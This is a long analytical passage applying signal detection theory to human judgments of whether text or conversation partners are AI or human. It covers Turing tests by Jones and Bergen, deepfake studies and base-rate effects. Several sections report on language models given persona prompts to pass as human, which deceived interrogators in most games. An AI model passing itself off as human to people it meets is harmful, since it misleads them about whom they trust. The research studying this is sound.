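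The ROC curve plots the three pairs of rates, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the corner at 0% and 0%, for a judge who never answers "human", to the corner at 100% and 100%, for one who always does. If the judges had no sensitivity, all the points would lie on the diagonal between these corners. The better the judges separate the two kinds of text, the further the curve rises above that diagonal.

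The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect separation. Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.655 here. Comparing every human text with every machine text gives the same number. The human text has the higher rating in 5,350 of the 10,000 pairs, and the two tie in 2,400. Counting each tie as half gives 6,550 out of 10,000. Signal detection theory predicts that judges would have this same accuracy if they had to pick the human text from each pair.

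Landy explains that researchers can also get several points on the ROC curve by moving the judges' actual cut-off, for example by asking for stricter verdicts in one block of trials than in another. Ratings need only one block, but judges have to use the rating scale consistently. If a judge's idea of "probably human" drifts during the session, the ratings become noisier and the AUC falls.

### When the two curves have different spreads

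Converting both rates to z values turns the ROC curve into a straight line if the human and machine curves are both bell-shaped. If they also have the same spread, the line has a slope of 1, because moving the cut-off by one standard deviation of the machine curve also moves it by one standard deviation of the human curve. In the invented example, the slope between the outer points is (1.28 + 0.25) / (0.67 + 0.84), or about 1.01, so equal spread fits well. Unlike a single pair of rates, these data can test the equal-spread model, because the three cut-offs supply six rates and the model has only four unknowns (d′ and the three cut-offs).

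In general, the slope is the spread of the machine curve divided by the spread of the human curve. If machine texts are more uniform than human ones, the slope is below 1. An earlier example had a machine spread of 1, a human spread of 1.5 and centres one unit apart, for a slope of 0.67. Here is what happens to d′ as the cut-off moves, measured from the centre of the machine curve:

| Cut-off | Humans called human | Machines called human | d′ |
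|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 2% | 1.33 |

Each one-unit increase in strictness is a full standard deviation for the machine texts but only two-thirds of one for the human texts, so d′ rises by 1/3 per unit. A very lenient panel would appear unable to tell the texts apart, while a strict panel judging the same texts would appear quite good at it. Most panels in the published one-at-a-time tests leaned towards "human", so if human texts do vary more than machine texts, these panels' d′ values are probably too low compared with those of stricter panels.

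The usual remedy is to calculate sensitivity from the whole curve:

**d_a = √2 · z(AUC)**

When the spreads are equal, d_a is the same as d′. When they differ, d_a is the distance between the centres divided by the root-mean-square average of the two spreads. The example's AUC of 0.71 gives d_a = 0.78, wherever the judges put their cut-off.

For the invented ratings, the AUC of 0.655 gives d_a = 0.56, which is a little below all three values of d′ because straight lines between a few points cut off part of the area under a smooth curve. A smooth curve fitted to the same points has an AUC of about 0.67 and a d_a of about 0.61.

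Even d_a can't describe performance at every cut-off. Suppose a teacher insists on accepting 99% of genuine student essays. If the curves have equal spread and d_a is 0.78, the teacher will catch about 6% of the machine-written essays. With the same d_a but a human curve one and a half times as wide as the machine curve, the teacher will catch only 0.6%. For a particular use, the part of the ROC curve around the intended cut-off therefore matters as well as the area.

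### How confident were the judges of GPT-4?

In their 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to rate their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100. Those who judged GPT-4 to be human averaged 73, which is a fair sign that they weren't guessing, in the sense of choosing without an opinion. That average doesn't show that they could tell GPT-4 from a human.

All of those verdicts were wrong. The confidence behind them suggests that GPT-4 often seemed strongly human, but it could have done so even if its curve had coincided exactly with the human one. In that case d′ would be 0, and interrogators would feel just as sure about GPT-4 as about real people, despite having no evidence that could distinguish the two.

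If interrogators could tell GPT-4 from humans, their answers about the two would differ. To look for this difference, a researcher could combine each verdict with its confidence score into a single scale from "certainly AI" to "certainly human" and draw an ROC curve. Each interrogator played only one game, so the curve would have to pool people who may use the confidence slider differently, with one giving 73 where another would give 90.

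Jones and Bergen also plotted accuracy against confidence for each kind of witness. The more confident interrogators were, the more often they were right about ELIZA. The trend was weaker for the GPT models and reversed for human witnesses. For each kind of witness, only one verdict is correct: "AI" for ELIZA and "human" for a person. If interrogators were generally surer when they answered "AI", perhaps because one strange reply seemed decisive, accuracy would rise with confidence for machines and fall with it for humans, even if interrogators could not tell the two apart. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that interrogators knew when they had caught a machine but misjudged themselves with people.

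### Does confidence track correctness?

Metacognitive sensitivity is how much more confident judges are when they are right than when they are wrong. It differs from average confidence, which can be high even in a judge who is always wrong, and from d′, which measures how well a judge tells the two kinds of text apart.

Confidence ratings can be analysed much like the verdicts. High confidence in a correct verdict counts as a hit, and high confidence in a wrong one as a false alarm. Landy describes a measure by Maniscalco and Lau called meta-d′, which is the d′ that a judge with perfect access to their own evidence would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If a judge has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.5, the M-ratio is 0.5, and much of the information behind the verdicts is missing from the confidence ratings.

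The division matters because a poor judge's confidence can't be very informative. A judge with a d′ of 0.3 and no leaning toward either answer should be right only 65% of the time even when the evidence lies two standard deviations from the cut-off, which rarely happens. For a judge with a d′ of 1, the figure is 88%.

This makes some null results hard to interpret. In *Confidence without consensus* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists read 60 abstracts of urology papers. Fifteen were the original human-written abstracts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other 45 from the same studies. The urologists judged 62% of the human abstracts and 51% of the AI abstracts to be human-written, which gives a d′ of 0.30. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right (p = 0.749).

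But a judge with a d′ of 0.3 and perfect insight into their own evidence would be right about 61% of the time in the surest third of verdicts and about 52% in the least sure third. An experiment with 466 usable verdicts would fail to detect a gap of that size more than half the time. So Hack and colleagues' result shows that a urologist's confidence is little use for picking out correct verdicts, but it only weakly supports the claim that the urologists lacked such insight. For the abstracts by Claude, d′ was only 0.06, so even with perfect insight, confident verdicts would have been barely more accurate than unsure ones.

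A Czech experiment provides clearer evidence of a failure, because higher confidence went with lower accuracy in one group. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human and how sure they were on a seven-point scale. Participants who got no feedback until the end chose correctly 55.4% of the time. For each step up in confidence, their odds of being right fell by about 13%, and when they gave the highest rating they were right less than half the time.

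These participants tended to pick whichever passage they found easier to read. When that passage was the machine's, they were probably confident and wrong. Readability can't be the whole explanation, since the 13% figure comes from a regression that already controls for it. An ROC curve based on their ratings would probably dip below the diagonal at both ends and rise above it in the middle, a shape that no single d′ can describe.

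Participants who learned the answer after every pair were right 65.1% of the time, and the reversal disappeared. Their average confidence was 4.2, almost the same as the other group's 4.3. They were right more often at the upper end of the scale, but the positive link between confidence and accuracy was not significant in the regression (p = 0.086). Feedback seems to have changed which answers people felt sure about, without making them more or less sure overall.

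Confidence is also a poor guide to which judges are good. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to label 60 articles. The four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, had a d′ of about 0.1 and an average confidence of 4.03 out of 5. The five who often used them for writing had a d′ above 3 but an average confidence of only 4.39.

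Poor metacognition also affects the ROC curve, because the curve's outer points come from the confidence ratings. If unbiased judges with a d′ of 1 choose their confidence ratings at random, their verdicts are no worse, but the ROC curve becomes two straight lines that meet at the point for the verdicts. The AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.69, and d_a falls from 1 to 0.71. A low d_a can therefore mean that the judges' confidence ratings are uninformative, even though their verdicts are fairly good.

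The threshold models that Landy describes also produce two straight lines, so they are another possible explanation for this shape. In these models, a judge either detects something or doesn't, with no degrees of evidence in between. Such a model might suit an interrogator who looks for one giveaway and otherwise guesses. The ROC curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Few published curves, but some usable data

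Few published studies of people judging AI text report an ROC curve, or even an AUC. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.82 from a companion experiment with German chat messages. Students wrote the human messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the others. An AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a d_a of 1.29, well above the d′ of roughly 0.5 that is common for longer texts. Laubrock gives only the area, without the slope needed to estimate the relative spread of the human and machine messages.

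Confidence ratings can show sensitivity that yes-or-no verdicts hide. Laubrock asked four language models to judge the same messages, using five versions of the prompt. No model ever called more than 16% of the AI messages AI, but in some cases the models' confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages fairly well. For Claude Opus 4.6, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.90, so the model could often tell the messages apart but had an extreme bias towards answering "human". For the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34. As Laubrock points out, bias can't explain values below 0.5, because it shifts the criterion for all texts alike. GPT-5.4-mini's sensitivity was reversed, meaning that it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages.

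Researchers could draw more ROC curves for human judges from existing data. The largest dataset comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022). In six experiments, 4,600 people rated profiles from dating, job and holiday-rental sites on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Jakesch and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories and grouped "not sure" with the AI ratings, partly because this split the answers almost evenly. Accuracy in the main experiments was 50% to 52%. They report similar results with the full scale, but an ROC curve would also show whether the most confident ratings were more accurate than the rest.

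| Public data | Graded answer | Points on the ROC curve | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Five-point scale | 4 | Texts by GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Russell and colleagues | Verdict and confidence from 1 to 5 | Up to 9 | Only nine judges |
| Milička and colleagues | Choice and confidence from 1 to 7 | Up to 13 | Pairs, not single texts |
| Jones and Bergen | Verdict and slider from 0 to 100 | Many | One game per judge |

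Each annotator in Russell and colleagues' study gave a verdict and a confidence rating for every article. Together these form a ten-step scale from "machine, very sure" to "human, very sure", which can be used to compute an AUC, although Russell and colleagues write that they could not easily compute one with human annotators. The five frequent users of language models labeled 300 articles each, and the other four labeled 60 each. Even 60 ratings give a rough ROC curve, which is better than a single point.

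A graded scale doesn't help much without enough human texts. In a Japanese survey, *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, participants rated seven AI texts and one human text on a seven-point scale. With only one human text, the spread of ratings for it reflects disagreement between readers. It doesn't measure how much human texts differ from each other, which a researcher would need to know to interpret the slope.

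## How far do expectations about the share of machines move the verdict?

A judge who expects nine witnesses in ten to be machines should demand more evidence before answering "human" than a judge who expects one in ten. Signal detection theory gives the exact adjustment that minimizes mistakes. When humans and machines are hard to tell apart, this adjustment is so large that a small change in expectations can outweigh all the evidence in the conversation. Real judges seem to adjust much less than the theory recommends, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

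### The best cut-off

Before a chat begins, the judge's odds that the witness is human are the believed share of humans divided by the believed share of machines, or P(human)/P(machine). The odds after the chat are these starting odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the judge's impression is with a human witness than with a machine. In the equal-spread model, this ratio is the height of the human curve divided by the height of the machine curve, which simplifies to e^(d′x) at a point x on the evidence scale.

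The judge should answer "human" when the final odds are above 1, which happens when d′x is greater than ln[P(machine)/P(human)]. Dividing by d′ gives the best cut-off:

**c = ln[P(machine) / P(human)] / d′**

If the judge expects equal numbers, the logarithm is 0 and so is c.

This formula treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If they aren't, each share has to be multiplied by the cost of getting that kind of witness wrong:

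**c = ln[(P(machine) × cost of calling a machine human) / (P(human) × cost of calling a human a machine)] / d′**

Suppose a teacher believes that 75% of essays are machine-written, but thinks that accusing an honest student is three times as bad as missing a machine-written essay. The two products are equal, so c is 0, the same as for a teacher who expects half the essays to be machine-written and minds both mistakes equally. We therefore can't infer what a judge expected from a measured criterion unless we also know how the judge weighed the two mistakes.

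### Why weak evidence makes expectations decisive

The formula divides by d′, so the same expectation moves the cut-off further when the evidence is weaker. The table shows the effect of raising the expected share of machines from 50% to 60%, for a judge who considers both kinds of error equally bad. The lowest d′ is the value for GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment.

| d′ | c at 60% machines | Machines called human, at 50% and at 60% | Humans called human, at 50% and at 60% |
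|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.19 | 43%, then 9% | 57%, then 15% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 31%, then 18% | 69%, then 54% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 16%, then 11% | 84%, then 79% |

In the first row the machine's pass rate falls by four-fifths, although no witness has written anything different.

The drop is so steep because the likelihood ratio is small. With a d′ of 0.34, a witness who seems one standard deviation more human than the halfway point makes an impression only 1.4 times as likely to come from a human as from a machine. The judge began with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of "machine", so "machine" remains the more likely answer even for this rather convincing witness. With a d′ of 2, the same impression would be 7.4 times as likely to come from a human, and the starting odds would hardly matter.

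A judge in the first row gains very little by paying attention to the witnesses. If 60% of witnesses are machines, the best cut-off yields 61% correct verdicts, while answering "machine" every time yields 60%. A judge who ignored the share and kept c at 0 would get 57%. Someone recruited to question witnesses would be unlikely to call nearly all of them machines without considering their answers, so the formula is better used as a benchmark than to predict what people will do.

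### What did the interrogators of GPT-4 expect?

In the 2024 experiment, 301 of the 402 interrogators faced a machine, but the interrogators called about 48% of all witnesses human. Jones and Bergen had told them only that they would be randomly matched with "either a human or an AI", which most people would probably take to mean an even chance. Each interrogator played one game, so nobody could learn the true share by playing.

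The interrogators didn't know which of the three machines they might meet, so they had to use one cut-off for all three. Based on the d′ for each machine, an ideal judge who knew that three-quarters of witnesses were machines would put the cut-off 1.75 standard deviations above the centre of the human curve. That judge would call only 4% of the humans and 2% of the GPT-4 witnesses human. If the same judge expected half the witnesses to be machines, the best cut-off would be 0.43 standard deviations below the centre, close to the interrogators' actual cut-off of 0.44 below.

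So they judged almost exactly as if they expected an even split. This doesn't prove that they expected one, because people who expected more machines but adjusted too little, or who thought it rude to call a person a bot, could have judged the same way. But the calculation does show how much GPT-4's 54% depended on an instruction that left the share unstated.

Players in the 2023 experiment had more opportunity to learn how often the witness was a machine. They could play repeatedly, and the game revealed the witness's identity after every round. Often nobody else was online, so the same player met one machine after another. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games because the interrogator had faced an AI in each of the last three. User feedback suggested that these players assumed the next witness would also be an AI. Of the 4,730 games they analysed, 83% still had a machine as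 the witness. They write that the suspicion probably lowered pass rates for every kind of witness even after the exclusions.

If players did grow more suspicious as they went on, every witness should have done worse in later games than in players' first games, real humans included. Subtracting first games from the totals for several witnesses gives this comparison:

| Witness | First games | Later games |
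|---|---|---|
| Human | 63% of 308 | 68% of 485 |
| GPT-4, best prompt ("Dragon") | 51% of 709 | 43% of 146 |
| GPT-4, "November" prompt | 43% of 87 | 28% of 359 |
| GPT-4, "Quebec" prompt | 31% of 36 | 38% of 56 |
| ELIZA | 15% of 39 | 24% of 132 |

Results for the two GPT-4 prompts with the most games moved in the expected direction, but results for humans, ELIZA and the "Quebec" prompt moved the other way. Of the 13 machine witnesses for which Jones and Bergen list both figures, nine did worse after first games and four did better.

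The result for humans matters most because practice and suspicion both make machines fail more often, but only suspicion makes humans fail more often. The five-point rise in humans' pass rate may be chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12), but it is hard to reconcile with a large increase in suspicion. However, one-time and repeat players may differ in skill, and the exclusions removed the games in which suspicion should have been strongest. Those 2,104 games would make a better test, because pass rates for the same witness after one, two, three or more machines in a row would show how quickly players adjusted.

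### Experiments that changed the share

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of AI-written texts and asked people to pick them out. Detection studies usually fix the share at one half. *Warning* (2023), a study of fake speech recordings, acknowledges that its listeners were equally likely to hear a fake or a genuine clip, but that fakes were still rare in everyday life.

*Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) manipulated what readers believed about the share of machine texts, but asked them about quality rather than authorship. One group was told that AI had written every synopsis they were about to rate, when humans had written half. These readers gave both kinds lower ratings for readability and understandability. A belief that applies to all the texts alike should produce this pattern, but a criterion can't be calculated without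 verdicts on authorship.

In the experiment closest to a text study, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) showed 1,006 people 20 short speeches by Joe Biden or Donald Trump and asked whether each was real or fabricated. Some speeches appeared as transcripts, others as audio, silent video or video with sound. One group saw 4 fabricated speeches and the other saw 16. Nobody learned the share, and nobody found out which answers were right until the end. People had written the fabricated scripts, so readers of the transcripts were judging whether the politician had said the words, not whether a machine had written them.

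The group that saw more fabrications called speeches fabricated less often. Its accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher on real speeches and 5.8 points lower on fabricated ones, with no significant difference overall. In signal-detection terms, the criterion c moved by roughly 0.2 towards "real" and d′ hardly changed. An ideal judge who knew the shares would have moved the criterion much further, and towards "fabricated". Laubrock, who gave language models the same two shares, calculates that going from 20% to 80% fabricated should raise the log-odds that any given text is fabricated by ln 16, or 2.77. For people who are right about 65% of the time, as these participants were, that is a shift in c of about 3.6.

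Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high share of fakes and so say "fake" less often than they should. This would explain why the second group didn't become more suspicious, but not why it became less so. Perhaps the participants tried to use both answers about equally often. They would then have to call many fabrications real when 16 of the 20 speeches were fabricated, and call many real speeches fake when only 4 were.

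People do adjust in the right direction when they can see their mistakes. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tested deepfakes, here silent clips of a face that software had altered. About 180 people judged clips of which half were fake, and another 180 judged clips of which one-fifth were fake. Everyone learned the right answer after each clip. With real clips as the signal, the results are:

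| | Half fake | One-fifth fake | Ideal judge, one-fifth fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips called real | 72% | 84% | 96% |
| Fake clips called real | 27% | 45% | 72% |
| d′ | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| c | +0.01 | −0.48 | −1.16 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 78% | 83% |

The small drop in d′ was not significant, while the criterion moved substantially. This is the clearest case of expectations changing a pass rate without changing sensitivity. Fake clips passed 45% of the time when fakes were rare and 27% when they were more common, though the fakes in both conditions came from the same collection.

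Even with feedback on every trial, the participants moved only about 40% of the way to the best cut-off. Their accuracy was 78%, lower than the 80% they would have had by calling every clip real. A general tendency to adjust too little is a more likely explanation than a special dislike of being fooled. Such a dislike could justify the smaller shift if the participants considered missing a fake a little more than twice as bad as doubting a real clip. But the people who saw equal numbers of real and fake clips showed no such dislike, since their criterion was almost exactly 0.

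Feedback is a plausible reason for the difference between the two experiments, since a judge can't respond to the share of machines without some way of learning it. But the experiments also differed in their materials, in the number of trials (100 versus 20) and in the shares they compared, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback.

Two other findings show how easily a change in expectations can be mistaken for a change in ability, or the reverse. According to a review, *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Bozkir and colleagues found that leading people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their classifications. A greater willingness to call any face synthetic would also improve some classifications, even if ability stayed the same. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers read that at least one of five videos of Tom Cruise was a deepfake, and exactly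 one was. Among viewers who chose a single video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. These viewers had some ability to spot the fake, but because four of the five videos were genuine, most of their choices (60.7%) were still wrong.

### Suspicion in book reviews

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells readers what share of texts are AI-written, and usually nobody knows. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, using a language model to identify those that accused the book of being AI-written. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%). The share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) in the Generative AI category and below 6% in the other seven categories.

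The high figure has two possible explanations, which the reviews can't separate. If more of the books in that category are AI-written, readers who apply the same criterion as in other categories will make more accusations because they meet more machine text. Readers may also expect AI text in a book about AI and therefore need less evidence to make an accusation. Dibia considers both explanations and finds that self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, which fits the first. All 13 accusations in the category concerned three titles, so the high figure may reflect those books more than readers of books on AI.

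Reviews also differ from verdicts in an experiment because reviewers volunteer their accusations, so a review that doesn't mention AI isn't a vote for "human". Without known authorship, we also can't calculate the hit and false-alarm rates needed for d′ and c.

Older books partly get around this problem. Two of the accusations were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so both were certainly mistaken. Dibia also repeated the main comparison using only books published from 2023 onwards, where 35 of 640 reviews (5.5%) carried a flag. Subtracting those figures from the totals leaves 223 reviews of earlier books, of which 3 (about 1%) carried a flag. The gap suggests that reviewers weren't making the accusation against every bad book regardless of its age. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because some reviews of the older books were probably written before readers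 had any reason to suspect AI.

### Are people becoming more suspicious?

If people come to expect more of what they read to be AI-written, they should call human writing AI more often, even if the writing stays the same. Jones and Bergen's prediction is slightly different, since it concerns how capable people think AI is, not how common. Either belief is enough to make judges call real people AI. But an ideal judge who always expects equal numbers of humans and machines calls 84% of humans human when d′ is 2, and only 57% when d′ is 0.34. A falling human pass rate would therefore not prove that judges had come to expect a larger share of machines.

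The human pass rates in Jones and Bergen's own tests rose rather than fell, from 66% to 67% and then to 71% among the students. These groups came from different places and met different machines, so the figures don't support a drift, but they can't rule one out. The experiment with cloned voices did not follow opinion over time. Chatbot Arena did measure repeatedly, but its rise in "both are bad" votes shows dissatisfaction with answers that everyone knew came from machines.

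Some evidence also suggests that people are still rather trusting. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) compares the impressions people form of a message's sender when they know the sender wrote it, when they know AI wrote it, and when they don't know which. The impression formed without that knowledge should lie between the other two, and its position indicates how likely the reader thinks AI authorship is. In an invented example, if a sender scored 6 for a message known to be human, 4 for one known to be AI-written and 5.8 when the source was unknown, the reader would in effect be assuming a 10% chance of AI authorship. The study concludes that impressions remain overly positive despite the wide use of AI. People may hardly think about authorship unless asked, so they can be trusting in daily life and still be wary in an experiment that asks "human or AI?".

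A general drift towards suspicion is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly prediction. To test it, researchers could show the same mix of pre-2020 human texts and machine texts to a new but comparable group of judges each year. A change in the hit rate alone could reflect a change in the judges' ability. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell while d′ stayed the same, people would have become more suspicious of the same writing.

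## Does making judges choose between a human and a machine remove the bias?

Making judges choose between a human and a machine removes their leaning towards "human" and fixes the share of machines they expect at half. Judges can still favour one side of the screen, and they can consistently mistake the machine for the human. In the best-known test of this kind, judges consistently made that mistake, and a d′ below zero describes the result better than "indistinguishable" does.

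### What the comparison cancels

Interrogators in a three-party Turing test know that exactly one of their two witnesses is a machine, so they know the base rate is one in two. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give this as one reason to prefer the three-party game, since an interrogator who meets one witness at a time can err by calling everyone human or everyone a machine.

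Choosing between two witnesses also removes the effect of the judge's leaning. The judge places each witness on a scale of evidence and picks the one that seems more human. If a credulous judge finds everybody half a standard deviation more human than a neutral judge would, both witnesses gain equally and the choice stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this comparison involves no criterion, so the task is suitable only for measuring sensitivity.

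Making judges choose between a human and a machine removes only bias that applies equally to both witnesses. If a judge favors people who use slang, the witness who uses more of it has an advantage. This advantage counts as part of d′ because it depends on what the witnesses wrote.

Judges can also favour the left or right position. Landy notes that participants in forced-choice tasks often do this, and may also detect a signal better in one position than in the other, even though psychologists often call forced choice "bias-free". An interrogator who runs two chats at once and mostly watches the left-hand one could easily show both effects.

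### From proportion correct to d′

On the judge's scale, the human curve has its centre d′ above that of the machine curve, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Subtract the machine's evidence from the human's on each trial. The difference has an average of d′, and if the two impressions vary independently its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. An unbiased judge is right whenever the difference is above 0. This gives:

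z(proportion correct) = d′/√2

**d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)**

The proportion correct is 100% minus the machine's win rate. A machine that wins half its games has a d′ of 0, and one that wins more than half has a negative d′.

The same d′ produces more correct answers in a forced choice than in a one-at-a-time test because the judge has two pieces of evidence. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time with single witnesses and 76% of the time with pairs, so accuracy figures from the two designs aren't directly comparable. For the Czech readers who tried to pick the human passage from a pair, d′ was 0.19 without feedback and 0.55 with it.

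An unbiased judge's proportion correct also equals the AUC, even if the two curves aren't bell-shaped. Landy sketches a proof that divides the area under the ROC curve into thin horizontal strips. The height of a strip is the chance that a human item produces evidence at a given level, and its width is the share of machine items below that level. Their product is the chance that the human item lies at that level and the machine item lies below it. Adding up the strips gives the total chance that the human item produces more evidence than the machine item, which is the judge's proportion correct.

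This gets round the problem of unequal spreads, because √2 · z(proportion correct) then equals d_a and doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Some researchers analyse forced choices as if they were yes-or-no answers. They count "left" as a hit when the human is on the left and as a false alarm when the human is on the right, and then report z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The result is too large by a factor of √2. Moving the human from right to left shifts the average difference in evidence from −d′ to +d′, a distance of 2d′ on a scale whose standard deviation is √2. The correct formula is:

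**d′ = [z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)] / √2**

If a judge answers "left" in 65% of trials with the human on the left and 35% of trials with the human on the right, the uncorrected figure is 0.77, and dividing it by √2 gives the true d′ of 0.54. Anyone comparing published values needs to check whether the researchers have already divided by √2.

Separating the trials by side also removes position bias. Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 picks the left-hand witness unless the right-hand one seems at least one standard deviation more human. This judge is right 92% of the time when the human is on the left and 50% of the time when the human is on the right. Calculating d′ from the overall accuracy of 71% gives 0.78, but the formula with separate rates gives the true value of 1.

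If the human appears equally often on each side, position bias can only pull accuracy towards 50%. It can't push a judge with a positive d′ below 50%, because even a judge who always answers "left" is right half the time.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen released their three-party test as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human, and was not told whether the choice was right. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

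The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA. The plain prompt instructed a language model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Both prompts also included recent news and details of the game. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two leading models after testing five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

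The d′ values below come from the rounded win rates:

| Machine | Both groups | Prolific | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% (d′ −0.87) | 76% (−1.00) | 69% (−0.70) |
| LLaMA, persona | 56% (−0.21) | 65% (−0.54) | 45% (+0.18) |
| LLaMA, plain | 38% (+0.43) | 47% (+0.11) | 26% (+0.91) |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 36% (+0.51) | 42% (+0.29) | 28% (+0.82) |
| ELIZA | 23% (+1.04) | 27% (+0.87) | 18% (+1.29) |
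| GPT-4o, plain | 21% (+1.14) | 25% (+0.95) | 17% (+1.35) |

ELIZA's results provide a rough check on the conversion between designs. Its d′ in the 2024 one-at-a-time experiment was 1.21, which predicts that it would win 20% of forced choices. It won 23% in the forced-choice experiment, which used different humans and judges.

Because five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific participants, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. A typical conversation had 22 messages, up from 8. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (d′ about −0.32), LLaMA won 56% (−0.21) and ELIZA won 17% (+1.35).

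GPT-5's lower score doesn't show that the extra time helped interrogators, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMA and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison with the earlier Prolific games. LLaMA's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Both changes favour the interrogators, but neither is statistically significant on its own. Longer conversations plausibly help interrogators a little, but clearly not enough to make the persona models easy to identify.

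### Why 73% isn't indistinguishability

A 50% mark makes sense in a forced choice, because a machine that nobody could tell from a human would be chosen as the human half the time, no matter how credulous the judges were. But Jones and Bergen apply the mark in one direction only. A machine passes if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance, so it can't fail by being chosen too often.

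Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human in 185 of 254 games, and the 95% interval for its d′ runs from about −1.1 to −0.6. If they had been unable to tell it from a human, they would have split their choices about evenly. Instead, they mistook the machine for the human fairly consistently, and would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict.

Interrogators separated GPT-4.5 from humans more strongly with the persona (a distance of 0.87 from zero) than without it (0.51). The persona made the model much better at passing as human, but it didn't make its conversations harder to separate from human ones.

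Stanislaw and Todorov give two usual causes of a negative d′: sampling error, and people who press "yes" when they mean "no". Sampling error is practically ruled out by a result this far from 50% in 254 games. Confusion over the buttons doesn't explain the result either, since the same groups of interrogators picked the human in 77% of their games against ELIZA.

A general leaning towards "human" can't explain the result, because it applies equally to both candidates and cancels out. A preference for one side can't explain it either, as long as the human appeared equally often on both. If the human appeared more often on one side, that could in principle have helped the machines, but it would also have helped ELIZA and plain GPT-4o, which won fewer than a quarter of their games. The remaining explanation is reversed sensitivity, meaning that GPT-4.5 tended to seem more human to the interrogators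 than the actual humans did.

Jones and Bergen concede that a win rate significantly above 50% might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another as a witness. A successful machine need only seem more human than most people do, just as it might write better poetry than most people. This is a good defence of the claim that the machine can pass for a person. But one person beating another doesn't make the two indistinguishable, and a machine that regularly beats a randomly chosen person differs from people in some way that judges can perceive.

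A machine that wins exactly 50% of its games might still be distinguishable from a human. Suppose human witnesses range from very wooden to very lively, while the machine is always in the middle. The machine might win half the games, yet a judge who noticed that it was never very wooden or very lively could often spot it. Jones and Bergen's statement that a machine with a 50% score in this design is indistinguishable from a human is therefore a little too strong, though it is far more defensible than the same claim about a one-at-a-time test.

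A forced choice also doesn't show how readily the participants would have accepted a single witness as human. This matters outside the laboratory, where people usually meet one stranger at a time and have to decide whether to trust them. With a d′ of −0.87, judges who accepted 67% of humans as human, as the 2024 interrogators did, would accept about 90% of GPT-4.5 witnesses. Very wary judges who accepted only 30% of humans would still accept about 64% of the machines.

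### The persona and the people it competed with

The persona moved GPT-4.5 from +0.51 to −0.87, a shift of nearly 1.4 standard deviations in how human it seemed relative to its opponents. For LLaMA the shift was about 0.6. GPT-4.5's 73% therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, which the researchers had selected because it did well in earlier trials.

Jones and Bergen reject the objection that prompting undermines the result. They argue that every system needs instructions and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right if the question is what such systems can do. The plain-prompt result is still informative, because those models were given the goal of seeming human but didn't find the winning style themselves. Bergen draws this distinction in UC San Diego's announcement, saying that the models may be able to appear human-like but be less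 able to work out what that would take.

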